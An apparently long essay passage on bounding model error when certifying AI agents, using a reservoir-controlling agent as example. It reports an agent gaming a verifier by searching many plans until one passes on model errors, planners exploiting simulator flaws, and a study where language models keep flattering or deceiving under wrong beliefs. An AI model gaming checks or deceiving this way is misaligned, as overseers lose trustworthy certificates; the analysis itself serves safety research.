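At an error of 0.02, the older bound allows almost any value between 0 and 100, while the tight one rules out half of that range. At 0.04, the older bound exceeds the largest possible value.

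The older bound is loose because it counts the same lost probability more than once. An L1 error of 0.02 can misplace 1% of the probability in each step. The usual proof adds 1% for every step, which gives a total of 100% after 100 steps and 200% after 200. The overlap argument counts each run only the first time it diverges from the model, so the probability of having diverged is at most about 63% after 100 steps and about 87% after 200.

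No general bound can be tighter than the new one. Lobel and Parr prove this with two models that share the same two states, one giving a reward of 1 and the other giving none. In the first model, the system always stays in the state where it starts. In the second, it moves from the rewarding state to the unrewarding one with probability ε_T/2 at each step. With no reward error, the difference in value between the two models equals the bound exactly.

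The older lemma is still in common use. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, a 2026 paper, states the standard version. When errors are small, using it does little harm, because the older bound is the best straight-line approximation to the tight one. A strong safety guarantee needs small errors, so the tight bound would do little for the reservoir. It matters more for learning systems with rough models and long horizons. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* uses Lobel and Parr's result to argue for training simulators towards a better objective instead of looking for a sharper analysis of the same error.

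### Water levels and other continuous quantities

Total variation works badly for a quantity such as water level because it ignores how far apart two predictions are. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that total variation is 1 whenever two distributions have no outcome in common. If the model predicts a level of exactly 100.00 metres and the lake reaches 100.01, ε is 1 and the bound is useless, even though the prediction was off by only a centimetre. They instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, it is one centimetre.

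When a system changes continuously, the model is usually a differential equation, which gives the rate of change in each state. Let δ be the largest error in that rate. Let L describe how sensitive the model is, so that two states a distance g apart have rates that differ by at most L × g. The gap between prediction and reality then grows at a rate of at most δ + L × g, where the first part is new error and the second comes from the error already present. If the model and the world start in the same state, the gap after time t is at most

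> (δ/L)(e^{Lt} − 1).

This is a form of Grönwall's inequality. The proof in *The Gronwall Inequality* (Howard, 2025) requires a sensitivity limit for only one of the two equations, so engineers can calculate L from the model without knowing how sensitive the real system is. They still need evidence for δ, at least along the path the real system takes.

How quickly the gap grows depends on the physics. A breach in an earth dam is unstable because escaping water widens it, which lets more water through. A lake with its gates shut is neutral because an error in the inflow accumulates, but the accumulated error doesn't cause further error. A lake with an open spillway is stable because a higher level sends more water over the spillway, which lowers the lake again. The table shows the largest possible gap in each case when the model's rate is wrong by 1 cm per hour. L is 0.1 per hour in the unstable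 system, and in the stable one a gap shrinks by itself at a rate λ of 0.1 per hour.

| System | Bound on the gap | After 24 hours | After 48 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | (δ/L)(e^{Lt} − 1) | 1.0 m | 12 m | 134 m |
| Neutral | δt | 24 cm | 48 cm | 72 cm |
| Stable | (δ/λ)(1 − e^{−λt}) | 9.1 cm | 9.9 cm | 10 cm |

The first two rows follow from *Grönwall's inequality*, a computer-checked theorem in Mathlib, a mathematical library for the proof checker Lean. After three days the unstable bound is higher than most dams, so it no longer rules anything out. In 2021, *Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed Stability* described a bound of this kind for a learned robot controller as "no longer useful for large t".

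In the stable case, the gap never exceeds δ/λ. This bound also follows from a variant of Grönwall's lemma in *A Contraction Theory Approach to Stochastic Incremental Stability* (2007). *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) surveys methods for proving that a system is stable in this sense, meaning that all its possible paths converge. It treats a learned component's error as an outside disturbance and shows that the error's long-run effect stays in proportion to its size.

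A ceiling like this is much more useful to the dam's engineers than a probability that rises towards 1, because they can add it to the specification as a margin. If they prove that the modelled lake always stays more than 10 cm below the crest, the real lake cannot overtop the dam as long as the model's rate is within 1 cm per hour of the real rate.

The agent's policy affects stability too. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound for learned models that holds only if γ × L_f × (1 + L_π) is below 1. L_f measures how strongly the next state responds to the current state and action, and L_π measures how strongly the policy's action responds to the state. If γ is 0.99 and L_f is 0.9, L_π has to be below about 0.12, so the bound doesn't cover even a moderately responsive gate policy. The condition is stricter than necessary for a dam, because it treats every response as amplifying the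 error, even one that lowers a lake that is too high.

### Variables that the model lacks

Lobel and Parr's bound compares the model and the world state by state, and it assumes that both have the same states. A structural error can break that assumption.

The reservoir model might leave out the gates of a second dam upstream. On a dry night when the lake is nearly full, the model gives a probability of almost 1 that the level will fall over the next hour. But the upstream operators opened their gates two hours earlier and the water is now arriving, so the real level is almost certain to rise. The predicted and true distributions of the next level barely overlap, so the per-step error is near 1 when the lake is already close to overtopping. Since ε is the maximum error over all states, the bound now allows an overtopping probability of almost 100%, however accurate the model is on other nights.

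A large error in one part of the model may weaken the guarantee only slightly if the policy rarely reaches that part. Suppose the model is worthless when the lake is within a metre of the crest and perfect everywhere else. If the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching that zone in the model, the flaw adds at most one in a million to the bound, because the model is accurate until then. This argument works only if engineers can identify the states where the model is unreliable, which they cannot do by lake level for an upstream release, since one can arrive at any level.

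The sum formula is another option. If releases make the model's predictions wrong in at most one hour in 100,000 on average, they add at most 8.8% over a year. The product formula would be risky here, because one release can last for many hours and is most likely in wet weeks, when both lakes are high. With either formula, the figure of one in 100,000 has to come from the upstream operators' records, and the engineers will ask for those only if they have thought of the upstream dam.

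Bian and Abate show how to compare systems that have different states. Each real state needs a partner in the model that has the same label, such as "overtopped" or "not overtopped", and whose next steps match to within ε. This works for a model that only groups similar states together, but not for the reservoir model, because it has no state in which a nearly full lake is almost certain to rise on a dry night.

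They also show that a careless definition of closeness can hide an error completely. For example, a lake might have 101 conditions whose chances of leading to overtopping in the next step run from 0% to 100%, one percentage point apart. Neighbouring conditions are almost the same, so an engineer might put all of them in one group and compare only the chance of entering the group. If the lake always enters the group at the safest condition in the model but at the most dangerous one in reality, the comparison finds no error, even though overtopping two steps from the start is impossible in the model and certain in reality.

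Collecting more data reduces this kind of error only up to a point. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses a method that fits a distribution over a simulator's settings to recorded data. If no combination of settings reproduces the real system, more data brings the error down only to the smallest value the simulator can achieve, which is above zero. A longer inflow record for the reservoir might include a few upstream releases, and the fitted model would then give every hour a small chance of a surge. On the night of a release the real chance is close to 100%, so the distance between the model and the real system would still be nearly 1.

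## Why average accuracy misleads when an agent optimises against the model

A bound that holds for every policy requires the model's largest error over all states and actions, which engineers can rarely measure. They can measure the average error on recorded data, but those data cover only the situations that arose under whoever was running the system at the time. An agent that plans with the model will visit other situations, and it will tend to choose those where the model overestimates how well it will do.

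### Records from one policy, decisions by another

Suppose the reservoir model is perfect except within a metre of the crest, where it misplaces half the probability in each prediction. Human operators kept the lake low and spent only 0.1% of their hours in that zone, so the model's average per-step error on their records is 0.05%. An AI agent rewarded for storing water might spend 20% of its hours there. Even with the model and the river unchanged, the average error would then be 10%, or 200 times as large.

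Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a second form of the simulation lemma that accounts for this. It measures differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and infinite when the first allows an outcome that the second rules out. The model error ε_m is the average divergence between the world's and the model's next-state probabilities, taken over the states and actions that the data-collecting policy visits. The policy difference ε_π is the largest divergence, in any state, between the new policy's action probabilities and the old policy's. If no reward exceeds R, the new policy's value in the model differs from its real value by at most

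> √2 γR√ε_m / (1 − γ)² + 2√2 R√ε_π / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, no policy can have a value above 100. The second term alone reaches 100 when ε_π is 0.0000125, and the bound then no longer rules out any value. ε_π is that large if, in some state, the operators opened a gate half the time and the agent opens it 50.25% of the time. If the agent does something the operators never did in that state, ε_π is infinite.

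The real error is usually far smaller than such a bound, but the formula shows that a good average score can prove little about a policy that behaves differently. Luo and colleagues note that some researchers let agents plan only a few steps ahead inside a learned model, say fewer than ten, because the error compounds so quickly. With hourly steps, that limit would be too short to cover a whole flood.

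### The optimizer's curse

Optimisation makes average accuracy more misleading, because it systematically moves the agent towards the model's errors. James Smith and Robert Winkler analysed this effect in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. If a decision maker has a noisy estimate of each option's value and picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high on average, even if every estimate was right on average before the choice. If the estimates measure risk instead and the decision maker picks the lowest, the chosen estimate will be too low on average.

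*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Applied to risk, it compares plan A, which has the lowest estimated risk, with plan B, which has the lowest true risk. A's estimated risk is no higher than B's, and its true risk is no lower. The gap between them, true risk minus estimated risk, is therefore at least as large for A as for B. B's gap averages zero, so A's averages zero or more, which means A's estimated risk is on average either correct or too low.

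The table shows the size of the effect when all plans are equally risky and their estimates carry independent, normally distributed errors.

| Plans compared | Average underestimate of the risk of the plan that looks safest |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 |

The first two figures are Smith and Winkler's. The next two are half the expected range of that many normal draws, using the formula in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). The last comes from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The effect grows slowly with the number of plans only because large errors are very rare in a normal distribution. It can be much larger if the model badly understates the risk of a few unusual plans.

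One thing that reduces the curse is real differences between the options, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* gives an average error of 0.54 standard errors for three options whose true values are one standard error apart. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in its simulation model.

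The other is shared error. If every estimate is too low by the same amount, choosing the lowest adds nothing to the error. All gate policies for the reservoir rely on the same inflow statistics, so their errors would be strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9 between any two plans, the figure for 1,000 plans falls from 3.2 standard errors to about 1.0. However, the shared error remains, so a model that understates storms still understates the risk of every plan.

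The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the decision may be sound even when the estimate of what it will achieve is wrong. That error matters less to an owner who only wants the best available gate policy than to anyone relying on a certificate, because the certificate is such an estimate. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected before the analysis. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for that adjustment would come from, which is a hard question for a new kind of agent with no record of failures.

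### Searching for a plan that passes

Searching for a plan that passes a verifier's fixed limit favours plans whose risk the model underestimates, just as ranking plans does. Suppose every gate policy an AI system proposes has a true overtopping risk of five in a million per year, and the limit is one in a million. The model's errors are independent between plans and give each computed risk a standard error of 1.25 in a million. A single plan passes only if its computed risk is at least 3.2 standard errors too low, which has a probability of about 0.07%. But if the system tries 1,000 plans, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%, and with 10,000 plans it is 99.9%.

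The owner then has a valid proof for a plan at least five times as risky as the certificate implies, and rechecking the proof would not reveal the extra risk. A system that revises its plans after each rejection could find such a plan faster than one that guesses at random, because it can use the rejections to learn where the model underestimates risk.

The number of rejected plans is therefore evidence about a certificate, and developers should report it. Engineers can also test the winning plan on a second model, built from different data, that the search could not access. *Towards Safe World Models* makes the related point that using a model to evaluate an agent gives a less valuable result if the model and the agent are not sufficiently independent.

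### Measured agreement between simulation and reality

How far selection can mislead depends on how large the model's errors are in practice. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated and real runs of a self-driving car turning right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They built a detailed digital copy of a California test track and simulated 1,294 variants of the scenario with different timings and distances. In about 2% of them, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which counted as unsafe. They then ran seven of the simulated cases on the track with a real car and a dummy on a moving platform.

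| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five unsafe runs ended in a collision with the dummy. The simulator was useful for finding dangerous situations, and its false alarms wasted little more than track time, but it was less reliable as evidence of safety. In the one failure among the 15 supposedly safe runs, the simulated car had kept 5.85 metres away, but the real one came within 1.94 metres. One failure in 15 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 32%.

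Fremont and colleagues also measured the worst deviation between real and simulated paths, using a metric under which a proof about the simulated car also holds for the real car if the deviation is small enough. The deviations averaged between 5 and 11, in metres or seconds. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough for guarantees about the real car.

More recent work replaces the hand-built simulator with a learned video model, which generates what a robot's camera would see after each action. Researchers compare a policy's success rate in the generated video with its success rate on a real robot. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their model preserved the ranking of policies and imitated arm movements well, but had difficulty simulating how objects respond to the robot (*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*). *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of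 0.877 between predicted and real success rates, based on 20 real and 50 simulated runs of each policy.

The highest figure, 0.983, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which tested each of six policies in the same 90 sessions, with GPT-5 judging success from the generated videos. The model received each policy's actions as a ready-made sequence, so a mistake in a generated image couldn't change what the policy did next.

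These numbers are impressive, but a safety guarantee depends on accurate failure rates, which correlation does not measure. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses correlation as a key measure of how well a model preserves the ranking of policies, and the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) considers such rankings valuable even where predicted and real success rates differ. That is reasonable for a developer deciding which policy to improve. But if three policies fail 80%, 50% and 20% of the time and the model predicts 40%, 25% and 10%, the correlation is 1 even though every predicted failure rate is half the true one. The samples are also far too small to assess rare harms. Even 90 sessions without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3.3%.

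Some of the errors make policies look more successful than they are. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks look easier than they were on real robots, although each policy had only five real runs per task. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that a baseline video model turned failed grasps into completed ones. A line fitted to that model's results gives a predicted success rate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds. A better-trained model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and removed almost all of the overall bias. That study compared both models with a conventional simulator, so the results don't show how either compares with a real robot.

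Models can also rank policies in the wrong order. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models ranked the robot policy Octo above the policy OpenVLA when they generated each video in only two computing steps, although OpenVLA performs better in the real world.

### Agents that find the errors

Those robot studies scored small, fixed sets of policies. A planner that searched for the best plan inside the same models would probably get less accurate predictions, because it could choose a grasp that works only in the generated video, which scores as well as one that works on the real robot.

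Simulators have had this problem for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who breed simulated creatures. In one case, creatures selected for fast swimming twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the simulator's arithmetic gave them free energy. The equations of motion were adequate, but the program solved them too coarsely for movements that fast. Checking the simulator's numerical accuracy on ordinary swimming motions might well have missed these errors.

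Some learning algorithms deliberately use an agent's tendency to choose actions whose rewards its model overestimates. Luo and colleagues describe R-MAX, whose model assigns the maximum reward to any action that the agent has not yet tried often enough in a given state. An agent that plans with this model seeks out unfamiliar situations, which is a good way to explore a harmless environment. A learned model that is unintentionally too optimistic about unfamiliar situations will steer an agent toward them in the same way.

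*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, lists planners exploiting unsupported predictions as a failure mechanism separate from prediction error. It proposes testing whether optimisation steers towards plans for which the model is very uncertain or known to disagree with other models. It also singles out "decision-critical" errors, which change a safety-relevant choice such as which plan ranks safest. For the reservoir, a 20 cm error in a dry month may change nothing, while a 2 cm error near the crest could get a dangerous plan approved. The survey found few studies that trace the whole path from a wrong prediction to harm, so nobody can yet say how often wrong predictions lead to harm in deployed systems.

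### When the surroundings respond to the agent

Both forms of the simulation lemma assume that the world's transition probabilities stay the same when the policy changes. That is reasonable for rain but not for people. If the operators of the upstream dam notice that the new agent always makes room before a storm, they may start to release their own water later, because the lake below can now absorb it. Even if engineers had included upstream releases in the model, using ten years of records, those records would describe how the upstream operators responded to the lake's previous operators.

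The same can happen if another AI system controls the upstream dam and keeps learning. Each agent is then part of the other's environment, and an update to either can invalidate a certificate for both. More historical data would not help, because this behaviour begins only after deployment.

### Learning inside a wrong model

An agent's actions also determine what it learns. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) study an agent that can represent only a limited family of models, none of them correct. The agent adopts the model that best fits the data from its own actions, then acts optimally according to that model, and those actions produce more data. Bad behaviour can be stable in this loop even with unlimited experience.

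The main example is an assistant that can either flatter users or be honest. Suppose users approve of 60% of flattering answers and 80% of honest ones. In the assistant's model, flattery wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so the model cannot represent a world in which users usually like both.

If the assistant always flatters, it sees 60% approval and sets θ to 0.6. Its model then implies that honesty would get only 40% approval, so it keeps flattering. If it starts out always honest, it sees 80% approval, sets θ to 0.2 and stays honest. With these figures, the tipping point is flattering 75% of the time. An assistant with a correct model would always choose honesty. Under the wrong model, honesty is the only possible long-run outcome if users approve of honesty more than half the time and of flattery less than half the time. If they approve of both less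 than half the time, the assistant switches back and forth.

Xu and colleagues tested such predictions on six families of language models. In one game, an honest action earned 10 points, a successful deception earned 100 and a detected one lost 100, so deception was worthwhile only if the chance of detection was below 45%. Models prompted to hold overconfident beliefs, such as a detection risk of at most 10%, kept deceiving almost every time even as the real risk approached 100%. Models with very pessimistic prompts almost never deceived, even when detection was impossible. The experiment shows that such a trap can operate in language models, but not that ordinary training produces one, because the researchers imposed the beliefs through prompts and the models learned only from a window of ten recent rounds.

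The paper also criticises Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI. It makes the familiar objection that the model may be wrong, and adds that a certificate for a fixed policy gives no assurance about what the agent will do after further learning. A similar problem can arise if engineers update the verifier's model only with records from the certified agent. If the model wrongly predicts that one gate tends to jam, the agent will avoid that gate, and no new record will correct the prediction.

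### Bounds that survive selection

Choosing the plan with the lowest estimated risk is misleading when the estimates are right only on average, but it does not undermine a bound that holds for every plan. If each plan's true risk is at most its computed bound, that remains true of the plan with the lowest bound, no matter how many plans the agent tried or how it searched. The original simulation lemma gives such a bound because it uses the largest error over all states and actions. A proof that holds in every model in a set also gives one, as long as the set contains a correct model.

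A separate statistical bound for each plan is not enough. With 95% confidence bounds on 1,000 plans, about 50 would be too low, and an agent searching for low bounds would tend to find them. If each bound instead holds with 99.995% confidence, all 1,000 hold together with at least 95% confidence. With normally distributed errors, this means adding 3.9 standard errors to each estimate instead of 1.6.

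This protection has drawbacks. Luo and colleagues note that the largest error is hard to keep small or even to assess in practice. The resulting bounds are also pessimistic, and can rule out plans that would have been safe and useful. To describe the trade-off, Ben-Haim divides the gap between a plan's predicted and required results by the size of its likely error. Suppose one gate policy should leave 100 days of water supply, give or take 20, and another 90 days, give or take 5. If the town needs 80 days, the ratio is 1 for the first policy and 2 for the second, so the second is more robust although it should leave less water. If the town needs 88 days, the ratios are 0.6 and 0.4, so the first is more robust.

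The protection also does not cover anything outside the modelled set, and the agent's search can make those omissions more dangerous. If no model in the set includes the upstream dam, an agent rewarded for storing water will look for plans that keep the lake as full as the verifier allows. Those plans are the most likely to send water over the crest if the upstream dam releases water unexpectedly.

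## How computational science tests a model against reality

Every bound in the last two sections requires a figure for the model's error. Engineers who simulate aircraft, bridges and reactors have a routine for measuring it. They check that the program solves its equations, estimate the remaining numerical error, carry the uncertainty in the inputs through to the prediction, and only then compare the prediction with an experiment. The order matters because engineers who go straight to the comparison may misjudge the source of an error. If a programming mistake makes a simulated flood peak 20 cm too high, they may change the physics instead of fixing the program.

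In *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, Roy and Oberkampf (2011) apply their framework to a wind tunnel that accelerates air to eight times the speed of sound. The air cools as it expands, and below 80 K it can condense and damage the object being tested. One run of their simulation predicts 85.3 K, which looks safe.

### Checking the program and refining the grid

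Code verification starts with problems that have an exact answer. Few realistic problems have one, so engineers also manufacture problems that do. They choose a formula for the solution, work out what extra terms the equations need for that formula to satisfy them, add those terms to the program, and check whether its output matches the formula.

Checking how fast a simulation's error shrinks is a more demanding test than checking the size of the error. Most simulations divide space into cells, which introduces an inaccuracy called discretisation error. In a "second-order" method, halving the cell width should cut this error to a quarter. A program with a mistake may still give plausible answers, but its error will often shrink at the wrong rate. Roy and Oberkampf's program approached the exact solution for the tunnel at the expected rate.

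Solution verification has to manage without an exact answer. The usual method is to repeat the calculation on finer and finer grids:

| Cells | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|
| 128 | 85.307 K |
| 256 | 85.824 K |
| 512 | 85.954 K |

The first refinement changes the temperature by 0.517 K and the next by 0.130 K, about a quarter as much. If this pattern continues, all further refinements together will add about 0.04 K, so by Richardson extrapolation the equations' exact solution is close to 86.00 K. The 128-cell grid, which Roy and Oberkampf use for the rest of the work because it needs little computation, therefore gives a temperature about 0.69 K too low. They multiply this error by a safety factor of 1.25 and allow 0.86 K for numerical error.

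The method works only once the grid is fine enough for the error to shrink at its expected rate, which Roy and Oberkampf consider extremely difficult to achieve in complex applications. But Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that engineers can do both kinds of numerical verification with high confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck.

### Carrying uncertain inputs through the model

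Some inputs vary at random, which specialists call aleatory uncertainty. In the wind tunnel, the temperature of the air before it expands differs from run to run, with a mean of 1,200 K and a standard deviation of 40 K. Other inputs have one true value that nobody knows, which specialists call epistemic uncertainty. The effective radius of the test section, for example, is between 0.13 and 0.14 m, depending on whether the air near the wall flows smoothly or turbulently.

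Roy and Oberkampf treat the two separately. They pick ten radii across the interval and run 100 simulations for each, with randomly drawn air temperatures, so each radius has its own distribution of predicted temperatures. The outer edges of the ten distributions form a "probability box", which gives a range for each probability instead of a single figure.

This separation matters for a safety claim. Suppose the reservoir's chance of overtopping is one in 10 million if the flooded valley is smooth and one in 100,000 if it is rough, and nobody has measured which it is. Weighting the two cases equally gives about one in 200,000, which is wrong in both cases. The probability box keeps the whole range, and a cautious owner would use the higher figure, one in 100,000.

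Random sampling takes a lot of computation when the harm is rare. Estimating a one-in-a-million chance to within about 10% takes some 100 million simulated years. A verifier that works backwards from the harmful states avoids this sampling, but only in models simple enough for the calculation.

### Comparing one prediction with one measurement

The best-known procedure for the comparison itself is V&V 20, a standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for fluid flow and heat transfer. Hugh Coleman chaired the committee that wrote it. As Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, explains, the calculation begins with the comparison error

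> E = S − D,

where S is the simulated value and D the measured one. E mixes four errors. One comes from the model's assumptions, and the others come from the simulation's inputs, its numerical solution and the measurement. The aim is to isolate the model's part. Engineers cannot know the other three errors, but they can estimate a standard uncertainty for each, meaning the standard deviation of the errors it might contain. If the three are independent, they combine into the validation uncertainty

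> u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²),

and the model error should lie in the interval E ± u_val.

Suppose the reservoir's engineers have kept the records of one flood out of all their modelling. They feed the recorded inflows and gate settings into the simulation, which predicts that the lake rises 4.20 m. The gauges show 4.00 m, so E is 0.20 m. The standard uncertainties are 0.05 m for the numerical solution, 0.12 m for the inputs (mostly the inflow) and 0.05 m for the measured rise. Then

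> u_val = √(0.05² + 0.12² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.14 m,

and the model error lies between about 0.06 and 0.34 m. The model overpredicted the rise, which is the safe direction for a dam.

That interval extends one standard uncertainty to each side. If the combined error follows a normal distribution, the interval has about a 68% chance of containing the model error. For about 95%, the engineers have to double its width, which gives −0.08 to 0.48 m. At that level, they cannot rule out that the model underpredicted the rise by several centimetres. For engineers who assume nothing about the distribution, Coleman offers only rough guidance. When E is much larger than u_val, the model error is probably close to E. When E is no larger than u_val, the model error is probably no bigger than the other errors combined. Here E is 1.4 times u_val, so neither rule clearly applies.

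Roy and Oberkampf disagree with part of this calculation because they think numerical error behaves like a systematic bias, which leaves no basis for adding its square to the squares of random errors. If the reservoir's engineers instead add the full 0.05 m to the combined uncertainty from the other two sources, the interval widens to between 0.02 and 0.38 m. The difference is small here because most of the uncertainty comes from the inflow. Even a perfect numerical solution would lower u_val only from 0.14 to 0.13 m, so money would be better spent on stream gauges than on more computing power.

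A poor measurement can make a model look better than it is. If the uncertainty of the measured rise were 0.5 m, u_val would be 0.52 m, and somebody could report that prediction and measurement "agree within the uncertainty". But the interval for the model error would then run from −0.32 to 0.72 m, which leaves room for a large error. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that the procedure estimates an error and is not a pass/fail test.

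How much error is acceptable depends on the model's use. In a teaching example from ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026), a launcher fires a ball at 45 degrees. The simulated range averages 86.61 m and the measured one 80.26 m, so the model overpredicts by 6.35 m. If users need predictions within 7 m, the model fails even though this error is below the limit, because the combined uncertainty adds another 6.8 m, for a total of about 13.1 m. Most of the uncertainty comes from the inputs, above all the ball's drag coefficient, so *Introduction to VVUQ* recommends measuring that more precisely.

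### Comparing whole distributions

A certificate about rare floods depends on a probability distribution, and one flood can reveal little about it. The area metric compares the predicted distribution with the observed one. For each value x, engineers plot the predicted probability of a result no higher than x, and the fraction of measurements no higher than x. The metric is the area between the two curves:

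> d = ∫ |F(x) − S_n(x)| dx,

where F is the predicted curve and S_n the curve from n measurements. The result has the same units as the quantity itself. For a single quantity, it equals the Wasserstein distance used earlier for water levels.

Suppose the model assigns equal probability to yearly flood peaks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 m, and the peaks in four real years were 1, 2, 3 and 6 m. Three quarters of the probability is in the right place and the last quarter has to move 2 m, from 4 m to 6 m, so d is a quarter of 2 m, or 0.5 m. Roy and Oberkampf had no real experiment for their wind tunnel example, so they invented ten measurements for illustration. These average 82.4 K, about 3 K colder than the model predicts, and d is 2.89 K.

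The metric needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution and works with very few measurements. Its weakness for a dam is that it averages errors. If the model matches 99 yearly peaks out of 100 and underpredicts the worst by 2 m, d is only 2 cm, although the dam may fail in that one year. A vague prediction can also score well, because d is zero whenever a single measurement falls inside the predicted probability box. Roy and Oberkampf consider this leeway appropriate when the experiment left important inputs unmeasured, and they still include the width of the box in the total uncertainty they report.

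### How tuning hides a structural error

All of this assumes that the test data played no part in building the model. In practice, modellers usually adjust uncertain parameters until the output matches the available data, which they call calibration. A good match after calibration is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because the adjusted parameters may be compensating for something the model lacks.

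Suppose the lake receives water from a river with a gauge and from a side stream that the model omits. In ordinary weeks the stream carries a tenth as much water as the river, so the engineers multiply the river's inflow by 1.1, and the model fits years of records almost perfectly. Then a cloudburst over the side valley makes the stream as large as the river. The lake now receives twice the river's flow, but the model still predicts only 1.1 times that flow.

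O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, demonstrates the problem with a machine that turns effort into work. Without friction its efficiency would be 0.65, and friction takes a growing share as the effort increases. The model leaves out friction and has efficiency as its only parameter. The best-fitting value depends on where the data come from, even with an unlimited number of measurements:

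| Range of effort in the data | Fitted efficiency (true value 0.65) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.529 |

Collecting more data makes the modeller more confident in a wrong estimate. With 91 measurements between 2 and 6, the estimate is 0.528 with a standard error of 0.007, which puts it about 17 standard errors from the true value. The fitted model can still predict well in the middle of its data. With the value of 0.565, the model is almost exactly right at an effort of 3 but predicts 13% too much work at an effort of 6.

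Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to calibrate a model while allowing for its faults. They write each measurement as

> z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where η is the simulator's output under conditions x with parameters θ, and ε is measurement error. The new term, δ(x), is the discrepancy between the simulator at its best parameter values and reality. It is an unknown function, so they describe it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, and estimate it together with θ.

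For the machine, O'Hagan finds that this makes predictions within the range of the data reliable, and more data improve them. The efficiency θ remains uncertain because, for any value of θ, some curve δ(x) makes the sum fit perfectly, and measurements cannot show which pair of θ and δ(x) is right. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) cites Tuo and Wu, who showed that the method can give unreasonable parameter estimates. Outside the range of the data, nothing is known about δ, and predictions rely on the calibrated simulator.

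O'Hagan's remedy is to add knowledge about the discrepancy, such as the fact that the machine's loss from friction is zero at zero effort and grows with effort. This can help a great deal when engineers already suspect what is missing. It would not have helped with the side stream unless somebody had known about the stream, in which case they could have put it in the model.

Holding back some data for testing is the standard protection, but modellers often undo it. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes hydrologists who calibrate a groundwater model on one half of their records and test it on the other. The test typically goes badly, so they adjust the parameters again, which makes the second half part of the calibration too. Roy and Oberkampf would rather leave the parameters alone and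 add the mismatch between model and data to the uncertainty of every later prediction, so that the decision-maker can see it.

### From components to the whole system

Engineers can't produce a record flood to test a dam, so they arrange their experiments in a validation hierarchy, which runs from single components through subsystems to the complete system. For the reservoir, the lowest tier might include a gate motor on a test bench and a level gauge in a tank. The middle tier might include a scale model of the spillway, which would show how water flows past several gates at once. The top tier is the dam itself during an actual flood.

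Experiments low in the hierarchy are cheap, and engineers can repeat them and measure every input. They also make errors easier to trace. If the whole-dam simulation predicts a water level 20 cm too high, the cause could be the inflow, the gates or the shape of the lake bed, and two errors may be partly cancelling each other. A mismatch on the test bench can only come from the motor model or the bench.

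Success in the lower tiers does not guarantee success at the top, because the parts interact. Every gate may pass its own test, and a flood may still bring down enough timber to block three of them in the same hour. Data from the top tier are scarce in most fields. ASME notes that the outputs people care about often require tests of the whole system, and that engineers frequently have to fill the gap with approximation and judgment. Roy and Oberkampf say that their framework does not cover the case where most of the data come from lower tiers. One of ASME's (2026) standards for nuclear power, VVUQ 30.1, addresses part of the problem by covering how the behaviour of a scaled-down test facility differs from that of the real plant.

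### Beyond the tested conditions

The validation domain is the range of conditions in which engineers have compared the model with measurements. The conditions of use usually extend beyond it. *Model Validation and Prediction*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2012 report on complex models quoted earlier, gives an example. Experimenters time a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball dropped from heights of up to 60 m, and want to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 m. The height is clearly an extrapolation. The softball's size and density are within the range of the other three balls, but its surface is different and the model has no variable for surface texture. The chapter calls the right adjustment for such differences an open question.

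The softball example shows that a map of the validation domain can mislead, because engineers draw it using the model's own variables. A wet night with a familiar lake level and inflow rate would appear in the middle of the reservoir's map, even if the dam upstream had just opened its gates for the first time in 20 years.

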